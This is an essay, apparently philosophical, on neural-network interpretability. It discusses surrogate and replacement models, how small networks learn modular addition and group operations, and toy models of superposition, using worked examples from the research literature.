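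Páez argues that a surrogate is also not a minimal causal model, which keeps only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. (Batterman and Rice's minimal model is a different concept.) There should be only one correct set of such factors, but many different surrogates can fit a network equally well. Machine learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

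Suppose, for example, that a network classifies patients as high-risk only if they are over 50 and have high cholesterol. Of 100 patients, 45 meet both conditions, 45 meet neither, 5 are over 50 with normal cholesterol, and 5 are younger with high cholesterol. The one-line surrogate "over 50" agrees with the network on 95 patients, and so does "high cholesterol". For a 60-year-old with high cholesterol, the network would switch from high-risk to low-risk if the patient's cholesterol became normal, or if the patient were 40 instead. Only the "high cholesterol" surrogate predicts the first switch, and only the "over 50" surrogate predicts the second.

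Some of the differences between surrogates fitted to the same model come from sampling noise. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest, pairs of trees shared an average of 52% of their corresponding nodes when each estimate used 2,000 samples, and 67% when it used 20,000. They proved that the trees converge to a single tree as the number of samples increases. But a different fitting procedure, tree size or distribution of patients can give a different tree.

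Surrogates can be tested against the network itself, so Páez seems to go too far in attributing their multiplicity to the lack of any ground truth. In the made-up case, the two surrogates score equally only because the test averages over ordinary patients. The ten patients who meet just one condition are enough to show that both surrogates are wrong.

### Does a surrogate have to be true?

On Páez's own pragmatic account, a surrogate provides understanding if it lets people use the original model successfully and work out what it would do if things were different. The surrogate must approximate the model reasonably well, and user studies must show that its intended users can follow it. How simple it should be depends on those users, since a patient and a safety inspector need different things.

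Calling a surrogate an explanation conflicts with Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the premises of an explanation be true. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model. Páez accepts that surrogates are false and concludes that people should stop calling them explanations, though a surrogate can still be "true enough" for a purpose.

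Rudin's argument works against surrogates meant to replace the whole model, but a simple statement about a network can be exactly true. Examples are "this network doesn't use the patient's postcode" and "this tree gives the network's answer for 95% of patients like these". The second can be true even though the tree gives a different answer for the other 5%, but it doesn't explain why the network gives its answers.

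The pragmatic account also depends on truth more than it seems to. If understanding a network means drawing correct conclusions about what it would do under other conditions, "over 50" is no use to anyone who wants to know whether lowering their cholesterol would help, however easy it is to follow. Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide how to change their habits. This is risky because the tree may correctly predict that a new diagnosis of a nail infection would change the forest's answer, even though the infection would not protect anyone from diabetes. Páez grants that surrogates don't provide the causal knowledge such decisions require.

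### Agreement that breaks down elsewhere

A surrogate can agree with a network on almost every familiar input and still mislead about how the network handles unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for this with small transformers that predict closing brackets. In a sequence such as "( [ ] { }", the next closing bracket has to be ")". They trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfect on new sequences, including arrangements of brackets not seen in training, but about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

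The first attention layer seemed to compute each bracket's nesting depth, and the second used this to find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions along which its queries and keys varied most in a sample of training sequences. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, its predictions often differed from those of the original, which remained almost perfect. The directions with the most variation captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These were enough for the familiar arrangements, but the original relied on finer distinctions for the unfamiliar ones.

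Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the network's accuracy. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original network on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified and original networks agreed less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce agreement. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For these predictions, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying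 a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

### Replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues studied how a network adds 36 and 59 using a replacement model that imitates the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. The replacement model keeps the network's attention layers but replaces its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

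Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, which helps explain why the replacement for the 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the network's output on that prompt exactly.

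Adding the error term makes the surrogate match the network exactly at the input where the error was computed. This is true by construction, so the match is no evidence about mechanism. Suppose a network computes x² and the surrogate is 2x. At x = 3 the network gives 9 and the surrogate gives 6, so the error term is 3. At x = 4, the surrogate plus the same error term gives 11, but the network gives 16.

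Ameisen and colleagues therefore also made the same changes in both models. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Freezing attention also leaves some behaviour unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to whatever marked 1945 as correct.

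Work from 2026 reports mixed results for these models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports some of the best scores for a new way of choosing which features are active. About 62% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the input, and the other 38% started at error terms. Agreement on outputs can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the prompts all came from the tasks under study. Given Friedman and colleagues' results, it would be risky to assume the same agreement elsewhere.

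Here too, different surrogates can fit the same network. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders that differed only in their seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and with a million features, only about 22,000 did. Most of the recurring features in the smaller transcoder corresponded to single neurons of the original network. They also tried keeping only the most active neurons and adding a fitted linear correction. This reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but matched the network's predictions better, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs does not affect those predictions.

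A replacement model can even be perfect on every permitted input and still have the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but it had no active features in the second. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs straight to the final answer. Erasing the two XOR results would break the real network, but not the lookup table. Training penalises active features, which encourages this shortcut, because letting an active feature write to another layer costs less than activating a new one.

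The same work compared two kinds of transcoder on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, as it completed a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model relied only on memorisation, while transcoders trained to imitate one layer each suggested that it also used general features for lists of verbs. Changing those features in the model changed its output from "sell" to "selling", which supports the second account, though nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

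One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which also penalises differences between the slopes of the network and the surrogate (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the surrogate becomes 6x − 9. At x = 4 this gives 15, much closer to the true value of 16 than the earlier 11, but at x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100.

### From one network to a class

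Even a faithful surrogate is fitted to only one network. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from ten neural networks trained on the same data about the origin of wines. Five networks had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the other five scored at most 0.741. A question about chlorides near the top of the tree distinguished the poor networks from the good ones almost perfectly, and no tree from a good network had one. A tree from any one of the ten would therefore have described about half of the networks poorly.

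To extend a surrogate from one network to a target class, researchers need the further premise that the other networks behave like the first one wherever the surrogate is meant to apply. If the surrogate M disagrees with network f on a share ε of inputs, and f disagrees with another network g on a share δ, then M disagrees with g on at most

ε + δ

The hundred BERTs show how much a surrogate's match to another network depends on δ. On ordinary examples, two BERTs gave different labels 6.9% of the time on average, so a surrogate that matched one on 95% of these examples would match another on at least 88% on average. But on sentences with subject and object exchanged, one BERT was right 66.2% of the time and another was never right. A surrogate that matched the first perfectly would give a different label from the second on at least 66.2% of those sentences.

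If the surrogate is supposed to show how the networks work, the premise must also include the claim that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects in every network. That requires a way to match the parts of one network with those of another, which may be hard when fewer than a third of the features recur between two transcoders of the same network. Making the surrogate more faithful cannot support the premise, which is about the other networks. Support has to come from testing a sample of them, from a proof that their differences don't matter, or from a framework theory that covers them all.

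## Small trained networks as exemplars: modular addition

The small networks that researchers have compared most thoroughly do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo p uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and returns to 0 after p − 1. Several teams have trained networks on this task and worked out how they do it, so it is a good test of explanation by exemplar, in which researchers explain one network well and see how far that explanation extends to others.

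### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. After about 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network had memorised their answers but did badly on all the others. Its accuracy on those others stayed low until roughly the 10,000th pass, when it rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden generalisation, long after memorisation, grokking.

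The change inside the network was more gradual. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could measure how well the network performed at each stage of training with only that method's contribution to the output, and how well it performed with that contribution removed. The method formed between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the loss on unseen questions hardly changed. Performance on unseen questions jumped only during the next 4,600 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights than memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits.

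Grokking depends on training conditions. Networks that trained on 60% or more of the questions generalised without delay, and networks without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. The networks that generalised immediately learned the same method, so an explanation of the method need not explain the delay.

### Numbers as angles

The method has three steps:

1. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/p, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k is a frequency, and the network uses several frequencies at once.
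2. It adds the angles for a and b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies, and picks the answer with the highest score.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With the frequencies k = 1 and k = 3, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Total |
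|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The right answer gets the maximum score at every frequency. With k = 1 alone, the answers 0 and 2 score within 0.38 of it, but with both frequencies the next-best answers score 1.6 lower. A second frequency matters even more when p is large. In the network that added modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.99 at k = 35.

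Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings. The later parts of the network relied on five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

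The account fits individual neurons less closely. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula involving a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Two of the four attention heads seemed to compute products of sines and cosines, as the second step requires, while the other two only made the embeddings larger.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different seeds, and all four used the same algorithm. Each had three or four main frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. The researchers also varied the prime, the number of layers and the amount of training data. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. The cosines accounted for at least 84% of the variance in the scores in all but one of these networks.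 In the exception, which had trained on 80% of the questions, they accounted for 64%. The first network is therefore a good exemplar of others with similar designs, although its frequencies don't predict theirs.

### The clock and the pizza

The algorithm needs to multiply quantities from the two inputs, and attention makes this possible because its weights vary with the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so attention could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned to add modulo 59. According to Zhong and colleagues, it used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock.

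In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between a and b on the circle. This midpoint lies inside the circle, and the line from the centre through it depends only on a + b. All the pairs with the same answer therefore lie in the same two opposite slices. The later neurons work out which slices the midpoint is in, and the score for answer c is roughly

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

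The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint's distance is 0.62 at k = 1 and 0.90 at k = 3. These add up to a score of 1.52 for the right answer. The sum 4 + 4 has the same answer but scores 2, because the two numbers are at the same point. A Clock would score both sums 2. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is so close to the centre that the Pizza can hardly work at that frequency.

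Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to a single frequency. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the Clock formula for about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one frequency and 91.4% with three, while a standard transformer answered all of them correctly with three.

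They also trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. As the share of standard attention increased, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Studying only the standard transformer would not have shown that the algorithm depended on the type of attention.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and with two to four layers the share fell to between 6% and 12%. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues' test for circles may explain part of the difference. It looked for a single frequency in each of the main directions of variation. A network with two circles of nearly equal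 size could fail the test, because the usual way of finding those directions can mix the two circles. They also drew the attention setting at random, so many of their networks were unlike those other teams train.

### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single abstract algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, several of these numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

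A prime such as 113 has no factors to divide by, but each frequency narrows down the candidates in a similar, less exact way. In the table for 3 + 5, the frequency k = 1 gives high scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 3 gives high scores to 1, 3 and 6, so only 1 scores high at both frequencies.

Under this account, McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs no more than a few randomly chosen frequencies, and that this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight for a modulus of 1,130, if the right answer must beat every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score with a probability of 90%. They trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers on many prime and composite moduli, and the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

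Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding were the one clear exception. They learned every possible frequency, and the number of possible frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number learned to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and looked at the totals reaching the neurons just after attention. If attention had already added the angles, these totals would have depended only on a + b. Instead, in both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, the totals at the frequency they examined formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds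 of newly trained networks gave similar results.

This is good evidence against the Clock account's claim that attention does most of the multiplying, but the two networks can begin the computation in the same way and still finish it differently. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the right answer's score depends on the gap between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They treated strong dependence on the gap as the mark of a Pizza, whatever circuit produced it.

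At least one very different design also uses angles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model that learned to produce a picture of the answer. The model grokked, and when each number had only one picture, its activity contained the same products of sines and cosines.

### From clocks to other groups

The numbers modulo p form a group under addition, which means a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication. Earlier analyses had found that networks trained on multiplication seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this finding to looking for the wrong waves. One can multiply modulo a prime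 by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 = 3¹ and 5 = 3⁵, so 3 × 5 = 3⁶ = 1. If one puts the numbers in order of their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do. Two networks can therefore look different because of the method of analysis.

The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a more complicated group. Carrying out one reordering after another gives a third, and the result can depend on which comes first. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that should work for this and every other finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

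ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. In 50 further networks trained on the permutations of five objects, the choice of representations varied from seed to seed. They called this weak universality, in which networks share a general principle but implement it differently. Strong universality would require all the networks to have the same features and circuits.

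Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion, that the network combines reorderings without multiplying matrices. Suppose one reordering moves object 1 to place j, and the next moves whatever is in place i to place 5. Together they move object 1 to place 5 exactly when i = j. In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first reordering, depending on j, and the opposite of one of these numbers from the second, depending on i. The two cancel exactly when i = j. This neuron is active when the total is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed is active when it is negative, so if both are inactive, object 1 has ended up in place 5. With five objects, there are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and checking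 all of them identifies the final order.

(The set of all reorderings that move object 1 to place 5 is a coset, which is where the title comes from.)

A neuron of the kind that Stander and colleagues describe would also pass as evidence for representations, because any quantity that depends only on where object 1 goes can be written in terms of the entries of one of the representations, plus a constant. Chughtai and colleagues showed that their main network needed information about the combined element. This information made up only about 11% of the variance in the largest group of neurons, but removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The experiment does not show that the network gets this information by multiplying matrices.

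*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons combine. It also sets a stricter standard for explanations. A correct explanation of a network should help to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy with less computation than checking every question. On 100 networks trained on the reorderings of five objects, proofs based on the paper's new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every question. The explanation did not hold for some of the networks.

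The modular addition exemplar extends to other groups in its account of features, since neurons in networks trained on those groups also specialise in a few representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a theory of why this happens. In its simulations on a group of 21 elements, each neuron examined settled on a single representation. It is less certain that the account of the algorithm extends, because two careful teams disagreed about the algorithm even though they could inspect every weight.

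### Addition in language models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, but finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers a and b, the models seemed to turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, which Kantamneni and Tegmark described as a version of the Clock algorithm.

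For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342° and give 95. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100 but 36° apart on the circle of period 10, so the circle of period 10 helps to separate them, much as extra frequencies do in the small networks. All four circles repeat after 100, so 95 and 195 are at the same point on each of them. The straight part of the helix is needed to tell these numbers apart, whereas addition modulo p doesn't need a similar component.

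Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the models add the angles. An earlier paper by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gives a different account, in which language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one algorithm. On their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer scores highest because the most heuristics raise its score.

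The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts are more similar than they sound. Consider a neuron that fires when cos(2π(x − 6)/10) is above 0.9. The cosine is 1 if x ends in 6 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron fires only for numbers that end in 6. It responds to an angle on a circle, and it is also a heuristic about the last digit. The accounts differ on the next step. A Clock computes the angle of the sum, whereas a bag of heuristics could map input patterns directly to likely answers.

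Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 has elements of both. The model's separate paths for the last digit and the rough size resemble the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues, in which several rough constraints leave a single candidate. But that description is so general that it would fit many ways of adding. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, because when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than the paths they had found.

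The small network succeeded as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, because researchers who knew about the Clock algorithm knew to look for circles in language models. It was much less useful for predicting details. The frequencies in small networks vary with the seed, while language models share the periods 2, 5 and 10. Llama-3.1-8B also does not add months on a cycle in a single step, even though this task is modular and one would therefore expect the comparison to work best there.

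### When two networks use the same algorithm

Networks that answer every question correctly all compute the same function, but networks trained from different seeds almost never have the same weights. "The same algorithm" must therefore be a stricter standard than the same function but a looser one than the same weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They turned this definition into a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

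The test starts from the circuit that produces a behaviour in each network. It alters components outside the circuit to create variants of the network that should still use the same algorithm. It then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal activations into another's and back. The pair scores 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

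Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each procedure. Four of the procedures sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other, but 0.01 with the counting procedures. The test can therefore detect partial similarity as well as identity.

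They then applied the test to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could analyse a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion. However, the test still requires a circuit for each model, and some models from different families had unexplained similarities.

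Sun and Toneva's criterion, which they did not test on addition, shows why the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is hard to settle. No linear transformation turns cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b into cos(a + b) and sin(a + b). The test should therefore separate two networks at any layer where one has only added the points and the other has already added the angles. At an earlier layer, the two could count as equivalent. The test would also be stricter than the standard used by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who include networks that keep the angles of a and b separate in the same universal family because a linear projection turns that arrangement into the disc. No linear transformation reverses that projection, so Sun and Toneva's measure would count the two arrangements as different.

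One way to choose between these standards is to ask what each description predicts about a network that nobody has examined:

- "It is a Pizza" predicts which questions the network will get wrong if someone removes all but one of its frequencies.
- "It narrows down the candidates with several frequencies" predicts roughly how many frequencies it will have, but not which questions will cause trouble.
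- "It represents numbers as angles" predicts only that periodic patterns will appear in its activity.

The Pizza description holds for small networks with a particular kind of attention. The second description holds for most small networks that add modulo p, and the third also holds for many language models. For this task, researchers have been able to cover more kinds of network only with descriptions that predict less.

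## Idealised toy models: superposition

Addition modulo 113 is a real task, but the best-known toy model in interpretability is a tiny network that only copies lists of made-up numbers. Researchers use it to explain how a language model could store a huge number of concepts in a few thousand dimensions. It might explain how language models do this, or only how a network could do it.

### Explaining how something is possible

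A how-actually explanation identifies what brought something about, while a how-possibly explanation identifies only what could have done so. The philosopher William Dray drew this distinction in 1957 when considering events that people believe could not have happened. A how-possibly explanation removes the reason for that belief without showing that the event had to happen.

Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, argues that people can learn from models that nobody has shown to represent anything real. On this account, people learn from a model if studying it justifies a change in their confidence in some hypothesis about the world. Schelling's checkerboard model meets this condition. Many people had believed that segregation required racist preferences, and the model gave them a reason to doubt it, although nobody had shown that real families move house by the model's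 rule.

Grüne-Yanoff also describes another view, on which a how-possibly explanation is an unfinished how-actually one. It gives a fairly complete story but lacks good evidence that the process and conditions it describes are real. On this view, further evidence can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one.

Some philosophers doubt that such models teach us anything about real systems. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (which uses "minimal" in a different sense from Batterman and Rice) objects that defenders of these models have not identified which properties of the models make learning possible. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* asks what justifies using a toy model to support even a claim about what is possible. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because a small trained network, unlike a checkerboard, is the same kind of thing as what it models.

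### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated one possible reason, which they called superposition. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap.

Their toy model receives a list x of n numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. It compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

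h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how strongly h points in each of these directions. ReLU, the usual nonlinear step, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and b is a list of biases. Combining the two equations gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The researchers decide what the features are like. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how much errors in it add to the loss:

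L = the average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the best network would store the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignore the rest. Storing another feature would reduce the error on that feature but add at least as much error through interference, because every active feature would disturb the outputs for the features it overlaps with. The ReLU removes some of this interference. If an active feature pushes the output for an inactive one below zero, the ReLU sets that output to zero, which is the correct value.

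### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single dimension. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions, and let the biases be zero. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Errors occur only when both features are active. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.3.

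Suppose that each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. They then collide on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. The alternative, W = [1, 0], stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second, which loses it on 5% of inputs. The sizes of the errors matter too. If both features have importance 1 and are active with probability p, the losses are

opposite directions: p²/3
one feature dropped: p/3 − p²/4

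At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 if the network stores both features and 0.016 if it drops one, so storing both is nearly twenty times better. The loss from collisions shrinks with p², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only with p. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that a network with no superposition is never the best for rare and independent features.

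Importance changes where the balance lies. Let the second feature have importance I, no greater than the first feature's 1. Storing both is then better than dropping the second when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If the two features are equally important, the threshold is about 57%. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 16%. At the threshold the two losses are equal, but the better choice of W jumps from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change, like water freezing, and found such boundaries in trained networks as well as in the formulas.

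The boundaries are sharper in some places than in others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases, and found regions where the best weights change gradually. He also found another arrangement, in which the two features point in the same direction when both are common and important. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, repeated the experiments and reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

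### Pentagons and other shapes

A network with five features and two dimensions stores only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features are always active. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, with directions that form a pentagon. Each feature then slightly activates its two neighbours, and a small negative bias removes some of this unwanted activation.

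To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction, |Wᵢ| its length and Ŵᵢ the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and one in a pentagon has 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important and equally sparse features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions like these. The features had split into pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others.

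The shapes depend on the features being nearly alike. In two dimensions, making one feature gradually rarer distorted the pentagon. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, calling it "too elegant to be true", but they expected superposition itself to occur in real networks.

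Very large toy models have a simpler pattern. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, with 50 active at a time on average. Although all the features were equally important and equally frequent, narrow networks gave directions to some and almost nothing to the rest. As the width m grew, more features got directions, until at a critical width all of them did. If E is the average number of active features, the critical width grows in proportion to

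E ln(n/E)

Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 therefore raises the critical width by about 74%. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

These results show that a layer with m dimensions can store more than m features. Mathematicians already knew that a sparse list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one, but their methods can use elaborate calculations. In the toy model, gradient descent finds a solution that needs only one matrix and a ReLU. The model is a successful how-possibly explanation of neurons that respond to unrelated things.

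The toy model is not yet a how-actually explanation of neurons with mixed meanings, because such neurons can exist without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons carry both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Evidence from real networks is needed to decide between the two explanations. Elhage and colleagues point out that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of neurons with mixed meanings rises in later layers, where features are probably rarer. The toy model predicts this trend, but the evidence that later features are rarer is indirect.

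### Are the assumptions true of language models?

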